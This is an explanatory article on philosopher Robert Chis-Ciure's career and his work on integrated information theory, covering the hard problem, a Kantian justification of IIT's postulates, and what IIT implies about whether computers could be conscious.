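# Robert Chis-Ciure: career and work on consciousness

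## Who is Robert Chis-Ciure, and what is integrated information theory?

Robert Chis-Ciure is a philosopher who works on the science of consciousness, the field that studies how experience relates to brains and other physical systems. He trained at the University of Bucharest and is now a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Sussex in England. His early papers interpret and defend integrated information theory (IIT), the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory that an experience is identical to a certain kind of cause-effect structure that a physical system specifies. His more recent work proposes ways to compare rival theories of consciousness and to measure intelligence in living things without brains.

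He now works at the Sussex Centre for Consciousness Science. Kossowska (2026) calls him a postdoctoral fellow there in *SCCS Organizes Unique Workshop on Computational Neurophenomenology*, a notice of 4 March 2026, and the centre's *People* page lists him as a research fellow in informatics. He belongs to the laboratory of the centre's director, the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who names him as a current member.

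### Training and posts

Chis-Ciure took a bachelor's degree (2013–2016) and a master's (2016–2018) in philosophy at Bucharest and entered the doctoral programme there in 2018. He also studied at the University of Lyon III in the first half of 2016, and under the consciousness researcher Antti Revonsuo at the University of Turku in Finland from October 2019 to February 2020. Chis-Ciure gives these dates in *Robert Chis-Ciure*, a profile on the website of Tononi's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where he spent January to October 2021 on a Fulbright scholarship.

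The same profile describes the plan for his doctoral thesis, which interprets IIT using Immanuel Kant's philosophy. Kant held that we can know objects only under conditions that our own minds supply, and he called the study of those conditions transcendental. Chis-Ciure saw a similar idea in IIT, because Tononi starts from the structure of experience and reasons from it to the physical world. He planned to ask whether a Kantian argument can justify IIT's step from claims about experience to claims about matter, whether IIT's central identity works as a first principle that makes inquiry possible, and how IIT's form of idealism compares with Kant's.

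The last part of the thesis compared IIT with theories that draw on the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's proposal that living things persist by keeping down the mismatch between what they expect and what they sense. In 2021, Chis-Ciure thought Friston's framework missed the essential thing about consciousness, that it exists for the conscious system itself, because the framework defines information from an outside observer's point of view. His later work at Sussex nevertheless uses mathematical tools from Friston's school. This doesn't strictly contradict his earlier view, since one can model features of experience with a formalism and still doubt that it captures what experience is, but his working methods have clearly changed.

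In 2021 he expected to defend his thesis at the beginning of 2022. He then became a postdoctoral fellow at New York University, again with Fulbright support, under David Chalmers, the philosopher who named the "hard problem" of why experience accompanies physical processes at all. Neither the Fulbright Scholar Program's *Robert Andrei Chis Ciure* nor his later profiles give the thesis's title or defence date, though the postdoctoral post implies that he had the degree by then.

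Another fellowship, from the Tatiana Foundation in Madrid, took him to the laboratory of Georg Northoff, a neuroscientist at the University of Ottawa. The dates of the New York and Tatiana posts are hard to separate. *A measure centrality index for systematic empirical comparison of consciousness theories* (Chis-Ciure, Melloni and Northoff, 2024), which the journal received in February 2024, lists his affiliations as New York University, the foundation's International Center for Neuroscience and Ethics, and the Wolfram Physics Project. By 2025 he was publishing from Sussex, so he moved between those dates. The European Research Council pays his salary there through Seth's grant "CONSCIOUS".

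He has two affiliations outside the university. The Wolfram Institute's *Robert Chis-Ciure*, the fullest summary of his career, describes him as an affiliated researcher who works on "various projects" there, but doesn't name any. He also chairs meetings of the Theoretical Neurobiology Group for the Active Inference Institute. These are Friston's own research group meetings, held once or twice a week and posted on YouTube, according to the Active Inference Institute's *November 2025 Newsletter* (2025).

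### Computational neurophenomenology and Phenomenomics

According to the Wolfram Institute, his research at Sussex has two themes, formal accounts of emergence and computational neurophenomenology. Phenomenology is the disciplined description of experience from the first-person point of view, a tradition that goes back to the philosopher Edmund Husserl. In the 1990s the biologist Francisco Varela proposed combining it with neuroscience and called the result neurophenomenology. *A Rosetta Stone Hypothesis for Neurophenomenology* (2024) locates the novelty of Varela's programme in what he called generative passages, in which descriptions of experience and models of the brain constrain each other. Varela wanted more than a list of which brain events go with which reports, and he was not offering a theory to distinguish conscious processes from unconscious ones.

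For example, a note in a melody seems to linger for a moment after it has stopped. A phenomenologist describes this lingering as exactly as possible. A modeller then specifies a process that would keep a trace of the recent past in the form described, and uses it to predict brain signals or what listeners will report. If the prediction fails, the model or the description may be wrong, so the researchers re-examine both.

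Varela and his early followers sought the common language in the mathematics of dynamical systems. In *From Generative Models to Generative Passages* (2022), Ramstead, Seth and colleagues instead use generative models, which represent how hidden causes in the world produce sensory signals. In predictive coding, one use of such models, the brain compares its predictions with incoming signals and uses the error to correct itself. In active inference, an organism can also reduce the error by acting to make the world fit its predictions. According to the Wolfram Institute's profile, Chis-Ciure and his colleagues combine the two formalisms to model various properties of experience, and test the models experimentally.

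He and Ishan Singhal, another fellow at Sussex, organised a workshop on the subject for 22–29 March 2026, with places for 18 early-career researchers in a cabin in the Austrian Alps. Kossowska describes a programme with topics including pain, dreams, the self, and the effects of meditation and psychedelics. It also included time to discuss whether mathematics can describe experience well enough for this approach to work.

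Phenomenomics, whose name recalls genomics, is a more ambitious plan. Researchers would apply machine learning to very large datasets to describe comprehensively people's "inner worlds", and ultimately those of other observers. So far it is best seen as a research programme. The Wolfram Institute's profile describes it as a new "methodological paradigm" to which Chis-Ciure's modelling contributes, but mentions no phenomenomics dataset or findings.

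### Collaborators

His most frequent collaborator on IIT has been Francesco Ellia, a philosopher who completed a doctorate on the theory at the University of Bologna in 2021 and has been an honorary fellow of Tononi's centre since 2019. They wrote two papers together, one on whether IIT can answer the hard problem (2021) and one comparing it with neurobiological naturalism, the theory that consciousness emerges only from life and complex nervous systems (2022). According to Ellia's curriculum vitae at the University of Bologna, the papers grew out of conference talks. They presented the hard-problem argument in Urbino in June 2019, where it won an award for best presentation, and spoke on the same topic in Prague that August. In December they gave a talk in Rome on consciousness and complexity. In the acknowledgements of the doctoral thesis, *IIT an empirically testable solution to the mind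 body problem*, Ellia thanks Chis-Ciure for "countless hours of discussions about consciousness".

Chis-Ciure's later collaborations go well beyond IIT. Lucia Melloni, a neuroscientist at the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics in Frankfurt, and Northoff, who has his own theory of consciousness, worked with him on the 2024 article on comparing theories. In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (2025), he and Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University who studies how cells cooperate to build and repair bodies, propose a measure of biological intelligence. The paper cites a manuscript in preparation by Chis-Ciure, Levin and Seth, which is to connect the measure with the free energy principle.

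### Integrated information theory

Tononi first proposed IIT in 2004 and has revised it several times. The theory starts from experience, whereas most neuroscientific theories start from the brain and look for the processes that accompany experience. It begins with a set of axioms, properties said to hold of every possible experience, which people identify by reflecting on their own. For each axiom, Tononi formulates a corresponding postulate, a causal property that a physical system must have to account for that property of experience. Tononi and Boly call this a "consciousness-first approach" in *Integrated Information Theory* (2025). The current version has six axioms, each paired with a postulate, given here in simplified wording.

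| Axiom | What holds of every experience | What the postulate requires of the physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The experience exists. | The system has cause-effect power: its units can make a difference and undergo one. |
| Intrinsicality | It exists for itself, not for an onlooker. | The system has this power over itself. |
| Information | It is this specific experience. | The system's present state selects a specific past state and a specific future state. |
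| Integration | It is one whole. | The power of the whole does not reduce to that of separate parts. |
| Exclusion | It has definite borders. | The system consists of one definite set of units, the set that is most irreducible. |
| Composition | It has inner structure. | Units, alone and in combination, have powers of their own that fit together. |

Someone who watches rain on a window while a radio plays has one experience that contains both the sight and the sound, which illustrates integration. The experience also has composition, because it has parts, such as one drop to the left of another. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, explain exclusion as the claim that an experience has "unique borders and a particular spatio-temporal grain". This means it includes certain contents and no others, and flows at a certain pace. A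 brain contains countless overlapping groups of neurons that might each qualify as conscious. Under the exclusion postulate, only the group with the highest score among those that overlap counts as conscious.

The postulates do not follow logically from the axioms, so a critic can agree that experience is unified and still deny that the system underlying it must be causally irreducible. Defenders usually answer that the postulates are the best explanation of the axioms in physical terms, whereas Chis-Ciure has looked for a stronger, Kantian justification.

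The system's cause-effect structure is the full set of ways in which its parts, alone and together, constrain its past and future states. For a system that meets all the postulates, Tononi considers the experience identical to this structure, rather than something the structure produces. What the experience is like corresponds to the structure's form, feature for feature. Behaviour is therefore a poor guide to whether a system is conscious. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory requires "physical, not merely functional, integration". Two devices could respond identically to every input, and IIT could still count only one as conscious because their internal wiring differs.

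Φ (phi) measures the degree to which a system's cause-effect structure cannot be reduced to that of its parts. For example, consider two units, A and B, that are each either on or off and copy each other at every step. If A is now on and B is off, then A was off and B was on one step ago, and the same will be true one step from now. The present state narrows the four possible past states to one, which gives 2 bits of information about the past, since each bit halves the possibilities. It also gives 2 bits about the future.

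Cutting the pair in two means replacing the signal that each unit receives from its partner with random noise. A's present state then gives no information about A's past, because A took that state from B, and the same is true of B. The parts on their own provide 0 bits, compared with 2 for the whole, so Φ is above zero.

In a contrasting pair, each unit copies itself. The pair's present state again determines its past and future exactly, giving 2 bits in each direction. But here A accounts for 1 bit and B for the other, so a cut between them loses no information and Φ is zero. By Tononi's criterion, A and B are two separate things.

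In a larger system there are many places to cut, and the theory uses the cut that does least damage. In simplified form:

Φ = the minimum, over all cuts, of the difference between what the whole specifies and what the cut system specifies.

The minimum matters because a system is only as unified as its weakest join. Since the 2014 version, a cut may also block influence in a single direction. If A drives B and B never affects A, blocking the path from B to A changes nothing, so Φ is zero, and the same holds for any network in which signals only run forward. The versions of IIT differ in how they measure the "difference", so the figure of 2 bits belongs to this simple calculation, but the contrast between the two pairs survives in all of them. (The 2023 version also splits the older quantity in two. A lower-case φ scores the irreducibility of the system, and Φ adds up the contributions of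 everything in its structure.)

The cause-effect structure of the first pair has just two elements. A is on, which means that B was on and will be on. B is off, which means that A was off and will be off. The two units together add no further constraint. Each element links one unit to the other, so the cut between the units destroys both elements. Taken literally, the theory implies that this pair has a minimal degree of experience, provided that it does not belong to a larger system with a higher Φ. Tononi accepts this result, but many critics consider it a reason to reject the theory.

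Exact calculation becomes impractical for systems only slightly larger than these examples. Three on-off units have 8 joint states, 7 groups of units to examine and 3 ways to cut the whole in two. Ten units have 1,024 states, 1,023 groups and 511 cuts, and for every group one must also search through its possible causes and effects and try cutting each of those. The work grows exponentially with the size of the system, a limit that *Beyond mimicry* also stresses. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Treated as simple switches, they would have about 8 × 10⁹⁰ joint states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The calculation also requires knowing how the system would behave from each state, including states it never enters on its own. Researchers who apply IIT to people therefore rely on stand-ins, such as the complexity of the brain's electrical response to a magnetic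 pulse. Results from a stand-in are evidence about the theory only to the extent that the stand-in tracks Φ.

IIT is one of the most prominent and most disputed theories of consciousness. In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience. They argued that its core claims remained untested while the press was presenting it as a leading theory with experimental support. Its defenders replied that it does make testable predictions, and Chalmers, who does not subscribe to IIT, thought the label was far too harsh for the theory's faults.

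## How does he defend the foundations of integrated information theory?

Critics of IIT object most strongly to its claim that an experience is identical to a cause-effect structure, which seems to leave Chalmers's hard problem untouched, and to its step from axioms about experience to postulates about matter. Chis-Ciure has written a paper on each objection, and both papers reflect an outlook he set out in his 2021 research statement. He wrote that all knowledge arises within consciousness and "can never proceed as completely abstracting from it". He concluded that a science of consciousness has to begin with experience, and that our idea of an objective physical world also depends on experience.

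### The conceivability argument

Chalmers contrasts the hard problem with "easy" ones, such as how a brain tells two stimuli apart or controls behaviour. Scientists solve an easy problem by finding the mechanism that performs the function. But even after they have explained every function, one can still ask why any feeling accompanies them. Chalmers builds on this to argue against physicalism, the view that the physical facts determine all the facts. His argument uses zombies, imaginary creatures that match people atom for atom but have no experience.

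1. We can conceive, without contradiction, of a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious.
2. If we can conceive of such a world, and ideal reflection would reveal no contradiction in it, then it is possible.
3. If it is possible, the physical facts do not guarantee the facts about consciousness.
4. Physicalism requires that guarantee, so physicalism is false.

Some physicalists reject the first step because they think people who claim to conceive of zombies have overlooked a contradiction, like someone who claims to conceive of a largest prime number. Others reject the second step because people who know no chemistry can conceive of water without hydrogen, even though water is H₂O and could not exist without it. Chalmers, drawing on the philosopher Saul Kripke, replies that these people are really imagining some other liquid that looks and behaves like water, which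 is possible. The same explanation doesn't work for pain, because anything that feels exactly like pain is pain.

In *Facing up to the Hard Problem as an Integrated Information Theorist*, Chis-Ciure and Ellia (2021) argue that the debate conflates two issues, the Core Problem of Consciousness and the Layered Hard Problem. They tie only the second to the conceivability argument. Even for someone who gives no weight to zombies, experience exists, and a science of it should explain what it is, which systems have it and why it has the character it does. Chalmers's version adds a picture of the world in which experience is something beyond a complete physical description. A theory might therefore make progress on the core problem without refuting Chalmers.

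Chis-Ciure and Ellia think IIT can do more than that, because it "resists conceivability scenarios". If an experience is identical to a certain cause-effect structure, as IIT's central identity holds, then an exact duplicate of your brain has the same structure and so the same experience. A zombie would have the structure without the experience, which is as impossible as a glass of H₂O that contains no water. The identity also rules out a duplicate who sees green where you see red, because each feature of the experience corresponds to a feature of the structure, and a different colour would require a different structure.

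IIT does allow a weaker kind of zombie, which behaves exactly like a conscious system but has different internal wiring. *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia* (2019) lists "the possibility of zombie systems" among the theory's seemingly problematic predictions. These zombies don't support Chalmers's first step, which concerns exact physical duplicates.

### Does starting from experience answer Chalmers?

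IIT asserts an identity, but Chalmers can ask why anyone should accept it. A chemist can derive water's behaviour from facts about its molecules, but nobody can derive the taste of coffee from a table of the probabilities that a system will move from one state to another. *The Problem with the 'Information' in Integrated Information Theory* (2017) makes this objection using Chalmers's own "structure and dynamics" argument. Physical descriptions tell us how things are arranged and how they change. From such facts we can derive only more facts of the same kind, and what an experience is like seems to be a fact of another kind. The paper argues that IIT's notion of information is "purely structural-dynamical" and so leaves the gap between physical facts and experience open.

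A defender of IIT can reply that experience is itself structured. Andrew Haun and Tononi have worked this out for the experience of space. When you look at an empty expanse, every region you see overlaps, contains or adjoins others. Haun and Tononi match these relations to relations within the cause-effect structure of a grid of units. The reply is persuasive for space, since extension plausibly consists of such relations, but less so for the taste of coffee, which doesn't obviously have parts and relations that add up to how it tastes.

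The more radical reply reverses the direction of explanation. In his thesis, Ellia writes that IIT turns the mind–body problem upside down and "dissolves the hard problem". He traces the difficulty to a distinction Galileo made influential, between primary properties such as size and shape, which belong to objects, and secondary qualities such as colour and taste, which belong to the perceiver. Anyone who accepts this division places experience outside objective science. If they also take experience seriously, Ellia argues, they end up with Descartes's dualism of mind and matter. IIT avoids the division by starting from experience.

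This changes Chalmers's question. Chalmers asks why physical processes give rise to experience, while Tononi asks which physical processes could account for the experience we know we have. Even if we answered Tononi's question perfectly, by pairing every experience with a causal structure, we could still ask Chalmers's. Whether this matters depends on whether a physical world could be complete without experience. Tononi thinks it could not. He holds that only experience exists in its own right, and he uses physical terms operationally, to describe what an observer can manipulate and measure. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the current version of the theory, accordingly glosses "physical" as "operational".

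A theorist who takes this view need not reject Chalmers's conclusion, because his argument is against physicalism, and someone who thinks experience is fundamental can agree that physicalism is false. Defenders of IIT can therefore respond to the argument in two ways, which are hard to combine. A physicalist would say that the structure is physical and that zombies are impossible, while an idealist would say that there is no self-sufficient physical world for zombies to inhabit. Ellia and Chis-Ciure (2022), in *Consciousness and Complexity*, lean towards the second response, since they report that IIT's proponents take consciousness to be "ontologically basic".

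The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch suggests another option in The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Bayne, "On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness"*. She thinks IIT is in some ways better understood as Russellian monism, the view that physics describes only what matter does, and that conscious or "protoconscious" properties are what matter is in itself. A world could then have the same structure as ours but lack its inner nature, and this may be what we imagine when we imagine zombies. On this reading, the identity holds only if "integrated information" includes the inner nature as well as the structure.

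The 2021 paper is most convincing about the core problem, because IIT gives definite answers about which systems are conscious and what their experiences are like, and researchers can test some of those answers in people. The paper's answer to Chalmers depends on a prior commitment about what exists, which he could reject without being wrong about the brain.

### The step from axioms to postulates

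The reversal also makes the postulates more important, because if the theory starts from experience, everything it implies about brains depends on the step from the axioms to claims about physical systems. IIT's developers have described this step in different ways. In 2014, Oizumi and colleagues defined a postulate as an "unproven assumption" and called the axioms truths that need no proof. Albantakis and colleagues say they infer the postulates from the axioms. According to the IIT Wiki's page on *axioms and postulates*, the theorist asks what physical properties "might account for" each property of experience and reformulates the axiom in terms of cause-effect power. Ellia and Chis-Ciure write that the postulates give the causal reasons why experience is as the axioms describe it.

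These descriptions need different kinds of support. An assumption only has to prove fruitful, while an inference needs premises that make its conclusion at least probable. A translation has to preserve meaning, and "this system's causal power does not reduce to that of its parts" plainly doesn't mean the same as "this experience is one whole".

The philosopher Tim Bayne made the best-known attack on the axioms in 2018. He argued that an axiom of IIT must be self-evidently true of all consciousness and must constrain what a theory can look like, and that each of the five fails at least one test. If the axiom of intrinsic existence means only that consciousness is real, it constrains very little, because nearly every theorist already agrees. If it means that an experience depends on nothing outside itself, many philosophers deny it, because they think that the content of an experience depends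 partly on the subject's surroundings or history. The axiom of integration is not clearly self-evident either, because a person who hears a tone while their foot hurts may be unable to tell by introspection whether they have one experience with two parts or two experiences at once.

Bayne prefers to treat consciousness as a natural kind. Researchers would start from properties that tend to occur together and look for the mechanism that explains why, much as chemists studied gold before they knew its atomic number. Integrated information might turn out to be that mechanism, but the evidence would come from experiments.

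In the same symposium, Mørch replies that "self-evident" can mean evident to someone who examines their own experience. Bayne's externalists mostly argue from general theoretical considerations, so their dissent doesn't show that they find anything different when they introspect. Where introspective reports do conflict, she proposes that experiments could help decide between them, because a postulate that passes its tests supports the axiom behind it.

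In *Axioms and postulates* (2022), Niccolò Negro examines the inference itself. He was responding to Merker and colleagues, who had argued that IIT isn't a theory of consciousness because its formalism does not match experience. Negro thinks they failed to state the underlying problem properly, and he offers his own version, which he believes can help researchers rethink what IIT has to offer. In another 2022 paper, *Can the Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness from Consciousness Itself?*, he raises a "self-evidencing" problem. An explanation is self-evidencing when the thing it explains is also the main evidence for it. If I explain tracks in the snow by saying that a fox passed, the tracks are my evidence for the fox. That is a legitimate explanation, but I can be much more confident in it if someone also saw the fox. IIT uses facts about experience to arrive at its postulates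 and then uses the postulates to explain those facts, so it too needs independent evidence.

### A Kantian argument for the postulates

Kant took the word "deduction" from the lawyers of his time, who used it for an argument that someone has a right to what they claim. A transcendental deduction is meant to show that we have a right to apply certain concepts to objects even though we did not learn those concepts from observation. His best-known example is the concept of cause. David Hume had pointed out that we see one event follow another but never see that it must. Kant agreed that we can't observe this necessity, and asked what must be true for us to experience an object at all.

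In outline, Kant's answer begins from the fact that I can recognise all my perceptions as mine. They could not belong to one consciousness if they were unconnected, so something must combine them according to rules. Kant identified those rules with twelve basic concepts, the categories, which include cause, substance and unity. Nothing could become an object of my experience without being combined in this way, so the categories apply to every object I could experience. The argument doesn't establish that they apply to things as they are apart from possible experience, and Kant denied that we could know this.

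In *The Transcendental Deduction of Integrated Information Theory* (2022), Chis-Ciure applies this strategy to the disputed step. He argues that IIT has nine categories of its own, which he calls its "categorial lexicon", and that the axioms, the postulates and the central identity are all principles formulated with them. On this view, the axioms and postulates come from the same categories, so the postulates do not have to follow from the axioms. He justifies the categories by phenomenological reflection on experience and by a transcendental argument.

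Integration is an example of how this would work. The starting point is the bare concept of a whole that does not reduce to its parts. Applied to experience, this concept gives the axiom that the rain and the radio illustrated. Applied to a physical system, where to exist is to have cause-effect power, it gives the postulate that the system's power as a whole must exceed that of its parts taken separately. To get a number from this postulate, the theorist still has to decide how to cut the system, what to put in place of the severed connections and how to measure the difference. Chis-Ciure marks this last stage by distinguishing conceptual postulates from formalised ones.

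He can therefore answer the charge that the inference is invalid, because he does not offer the postulates as inferences from the axioms. He can also answer the demand for self-evidence, since a transcendental argument tries to show that a principle is indispensable, and people can fail to notice something indispensable. Mørch had already proposed a short argument of this type. We can't directly observe consciousness in an unresponsive patient or an animal very unlike us, so a science that covers such cases needs some principle that observation alone can't supply, and the most plausible source is experience itself. Her argument supports having some principles of this kind, but Chis-Ciure has to go much further and justify these nine categories in particular.

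Colin Klein's comment in the symposium shows how difficult that is. For centuries Euclid's postulates seemed obvious truths about space, and Kant thought we could know them independently of observation. Then mathematicians found other consistent geometries, and physicists found that one of these describes spacetime better. Klein suggests treating IIT's axioms as a definition of a class of models, and using research to find out whether anything in the world resembles those models. A Kantian faces the same difficulty with categories, because even if we need some set of basic concepts, a different set might work as well. Chis-Ciure calls this the uniqueness problem and seeks to clarify it for categorial lexica in general.

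Two further difficulties seem harder to remove. One is that using the same concept for two domains doesn't guarantee that it applies to both. A story can be unified even though the letters that spell it out have no effect on one another, so unity in one domain doesn't require unity in whatever underlies it. To close this gap, Chis-Ciure has to hold that we constitute the physical world itself with these concepts, and he does offer an account of objectivity in which the categories redefine the physical.

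But this move may prove too much, because Kant's categories apply to every object of experience, including rocks. IIT's postulates are supposed to pick out the few systems that are conscious, and rocks don't satisfy them. An IIT theorist could say that a rock exists only for observers, and that the full set of categories describes what it takes to exist for oneself. That restores the difference between rocks and brains but makes the argument less Kantian, because the categories no longer apply to something simply because it is an object we can know.

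### The fit with IIT 4.0

Chis-Ciure's paper appeared in May 2022, before the current version of IIT, but the list of axioms has changed little since then. In 2014 there were five, beginning with existence. *Mechanism Integrated Information* (2021) had already made existence a "zeroth" axiom, followed by five others, with intrinsicality first and composition second. Ellia and Chis-Ciure use the same five after existence. Albantakis and colleagues keep them all but move composition to the end, because they now identify the conscious system before working out its inner structure. Chis-Ciure's argument ties each axiom to its postulate through a common concept, so it can still hold when the order changes. He also distinguishes conceptual postulates from formalised ones, which leaves him room to accept new formulas.

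The current version's justification for the step fits his argument less well. Hendren and colleagues (2024), in *IIT Wiki*, set out three methodological assumptions behind it. The first is realism, that something exists independently of one's own experience. The second is physicalism in an operational sense, that to exist physically is to make a difference and undergo one. Under the third, atomism, the theorist traces this power down to the smallest units. Given these assumptions, the postulates look like a proposed explanation to be compared with rivals, which is more modest than a claim about what any knower must accept.

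Albantakis and colleagues also adopt explicit principles for choosing among candidates, including the principle that what exists is whatever exists most. That principle fills a gap in the exclusion postulate, since an experience's definite borders need not enclose the set of units with the highest score. Chis-Ciure would have to derive it from his categories or accept that it has another source.

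Realism raises an older problem for arguments of this kind. In 1968 the philosopher Barry Stroud objected that a transcendental argument shows at most that we must think of the world in a certain way, and the world might still be otherwise. Kant could accept this because he limited his conclusion to things as we can experience them. But an IIT theorist who tells a family that an unresponsive patient is conscious means that she is, whether or not anyone must think so. Cea, Negro and Signorelli (2023), in *The Fundamental Tension in Integrated Information Theory 4.0's Realist Idealism*, find a related tension in the theory itself, between the primacy of experience and the belief in a world that exists independently of our experience. A Kantian defence has the same problem, because it can secure the postulates by making the physical world depend on the conditions of experience, while the realist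 wants them to hold regardless of those conditions.

### The free energy principle and his later work

His 2021 objection to Friston's free energy principle also turned on intrinsicality. The principle concerns surprise in a technical sense, the improbability of a sensation under an organism's model of the world. If *p(s)* is the probability of sensation *s*, its surprise is −log₂ *p(s)*, so a sensation with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise and one with a probability of 1/64 carries 6. Computing this exactly would mean adding up every hidden cause that could have produced the sensation, which is usually impossible. The organism can instead reduce a quantity that is easier to evaluate, the free energy:

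F = −log₂ *p(s)* + D

D measures the distance between the organism's current guess about the hidden causes and the best guess its model allows. Because D is never negative, free energy is never less than surprise, and an organism that keeps free energy low also keeps surprise low.

Chis-Ciure called the information in the free energy framework "purely extrinsic". The probabilities connect an organism's internal states to causes outside it, and a scientist who describes both sides can assign them. By contrast, the 2 bits in the earlier example of two units that copy each other measure only how far the pair's present state constrains its own past. He did see some transcendental ideas in the free energy framework. It clearly resembles Kant's philosophy in that an organism's model limits what it can perceive as the cause of its sensations.

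The objection depends on what intrinsicality means. Someone in Friston's school could say that the expectations belong to the organism, because it holds them in its own internal states and acts on them even when nobody is observing it. Chis-Ciure would need IIT's stronger reading, that existing for oneself means having causal power over oneself, which is one of the disputed postulates. He did qualify his view with "at the moment".

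By 2025 Chis-Ciure had become more willing to consider evidence from outside experience. He and Levin make no claim about which living things are conscious, and cite other writings on the subject, including a solo work of his from that year. They add that most of the molecular mechanisms, behaviours and patterns of information processing that people treat as signs of consciousness in brains also occur elsewhere in the body. "To whatever extent" consciousness tracks such features, they write, researchers should take seriously the possibility that it exists outside brains. In 2022 he and Ellia had warned that behavioural and functional evidence is not sufficient for consciousness. The later remark is compatible with this, because it leaves open how closely consciousness tracks these features.

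## What has he written about whether machines could be conscious?

Chis-Ciure discusses machine consciousness mainly near the end of his 2022 paper with Ellia, which compares IIT with neurobiological naturalism. The two theories conflict on whether a machine could have experiences. Ellia and Chis-Ciure explain what each theory implies and why, but they don't say whether they think any existing machine is conscious.

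### Neurobiological naturalism

The neurologist Todd Feinberg and the biologist Jon Mallatt developed neurobiological naturalism to explain how consciousness evolved. They think a conscious animal needs features at three levels, each building on the one below.

- **Life.** A living thing has a boundary between itself and its surroundings, which eventually makes a point of view possible. Its cells work together, and it acts to stay alive.
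- **Reflexes and a core brain.** The animal has many cells, including neurons, and a simple brain that controls arousal and keeps the body's internal state stable. It isn't conscious yet.
- **Special neural features.** The brain has roughly 100,000 neurons or more, of many types, and receives signals from elaborate sense organs. It contains maps of the body and the outside world, marks what it senses as good or bad, and has more memory and selective attention. Signals travel up, down and across its levels, so it can combine what the animal sees, hears and touches.

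Feinberg and Mallatt chose the special features by first assuming that an animal has mental images if its brain demonstrably maps what it senses, and that it has emotions if it can learn in complex ways from rewards and punishments. They then looked for other traits that such animals share. They concluded that consciousness arose independently in several lineages about 560 to 520 million years ago, and that all vertebrates and arthropods have it, as do cephalopods such as octopuses.

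### Can the two theories be unified?

Feinberg and Mallatt had noticed similarities between their theory and IIT, including the importance of feedback between groups of neurons. To find out how deep the similarities go, Ellia and Chis-Ciure compared the two theories on five questions. Three are about what consciousness is (ontology), and two are about how we can know about it (epistemology).

| Question | IIT | Neurobiological naturalism |
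|---|---|---|
| What is the nature of consciousness? | An experience is identical to a maximally irreducible cause-effect structure. | It is a physical feature of living things with complex brains. |
| In what way does it exist? | It is fundamental and does not reduce to anything else. | It emerges when biological systems become complex enough. |
| How does experience relate to the physical system underlying it? | Any material will do if it has the right causal structure. | Only a living nervous system can produce experience. |
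| How can we tell which systems are conscious? | Find the systems with a maximum of Φ. | Check for the features at all three levels. |
| What explains the character of an experience? | The form of the cause-effect structure explains it. | Differences between neural states explain it, together with the fact that only the subject can have the experience. |

Ellia and Chis-Ciure conclude that unifying the theories is "unaccomplishable at the moment", though they don't rule it out in future. They regret this because the theories have complementary strengths. IIT has a mathematical measure but explains little about why consciousness evolved, while Feinberg and Mallatt have a detailed evolutionary history but no mathematics.

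The conclusion depends on how much agreement unification requires. Ellia and Chis-Ciure take their standard from the philosopher Wanja Wiese, who asks for a "minimal unifying model" that states only necessary conditions for consciousness and reveals assumptions that theories share. Both theories treat feedback as necessary, so such a model could include feedback and leave open whether consciousness is fundamental. Chis-Ciure has since moved in this direction, arguing with his co-authors in the 2025 preprint *Recurrency as a Common Denominator for Consciousness Theories* that all theories of consciousness tacitly rely on feedback loops.

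### What IIT implies about computers

Ellia and Chis-Ciure define artificial consciousness broadly, as experience in any non-living system made by humans. IIT allows for it because the theory requires a positive maximum of Φ but does not restrict what the system is made of. Under IIT, even a grid of eight simple units could in principle have an experience.

However, the system needs real causal power, and software has none of its own. Ellia and Chis-Ciure point out that simulating an ocean makes nothing wet, and simulating a black hole doesn't curve the space around the computer. Similarly, a program that simulates a conscious brain represents the brain's causal structure without having it. On this view, we should look for consciousness in the hardware.

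The analogy doesn't settle the matter, because some simulations do what they simulate. A simulated calculator, for example, really adds. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on what a system does will say experience is more like addition than wetness. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere*, use a similar analogy but acknowledge that the computer running a simulation is just as real as a brain. Under IIT, then, whether the computer is conscious depends on its own causal structure.

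Ellia and Chis-Ciure think that current chips fail the integration postulate because signals pass from one part to the next and never return. Most computers have a von Neumann architecture, in which a processor fetches instructions and data from memory and carries out the instructions in order. Ellia and Chis-Ciure describe this as a "strictly feed-forward modular organization".

### Two counters with the same behaviour

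Albantakis and colleagues use a tollbooth that opens its gate after eight coins to show how much depends on wiring. The booth's counter is made of three on-off units, which together have eight possible states. The counter moves to its next state with each coin and otherwise stays the same.

Two such counters can respond identically to every sequence of coins and still have different causal structures. In one, the three units form an irreducible whole with a Φ of 21.01. In the other, unit A influences B and C, but neither influences A, so the counter splits into two smaller systems, each with a low Φ. IIT implies that only the first counter has a single experience belonging to the whole.

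A third counter behaves the same way and is as irreducible as the first, but its Φ is only 3.64 because its parts have fewer causal relations among them. Wiring therefore affects both whether a system as a whole has experience and how much it has.

### Are computers really feed-forward?

A computer often uses its last result to calculate the next one, so some signals must return to where they came from. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) worked out what IIT implies about such a machine. They modelled a tiny von Neumann computer and programmed it to simulate an even smaller system. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) describe the design and results in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*.

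The computer has 117 units and simulates a system of four. A register stores the current state of the simulation. Another circuit combines this state with the stored rules to find the next one, and a buffer holds the result until the clock allows the register to load it. Each loop takes eight updates, and the computer goes through the same sequence of simulated states as the four-unit system.

The four-unit system forms a single irreducible whole with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole is not integrated, despite its loop, and breaks up into 24 small systems, none with a Φ above 6. A loop isn't enough to unify the whole if, for instance, a clock drives the other parts and nothing affects the clock. Marshall and colleagues attribute the result to the computer's modular design and to bottlenecks, central components that signals must pass through.

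They also had the computer simulate a different four-unit system. This system's causal structure was very different from the first one's, but the computer's stayed much the same. Treating groups of the computer's components as larger units didn't make its structure match that of the system it was simulating either.

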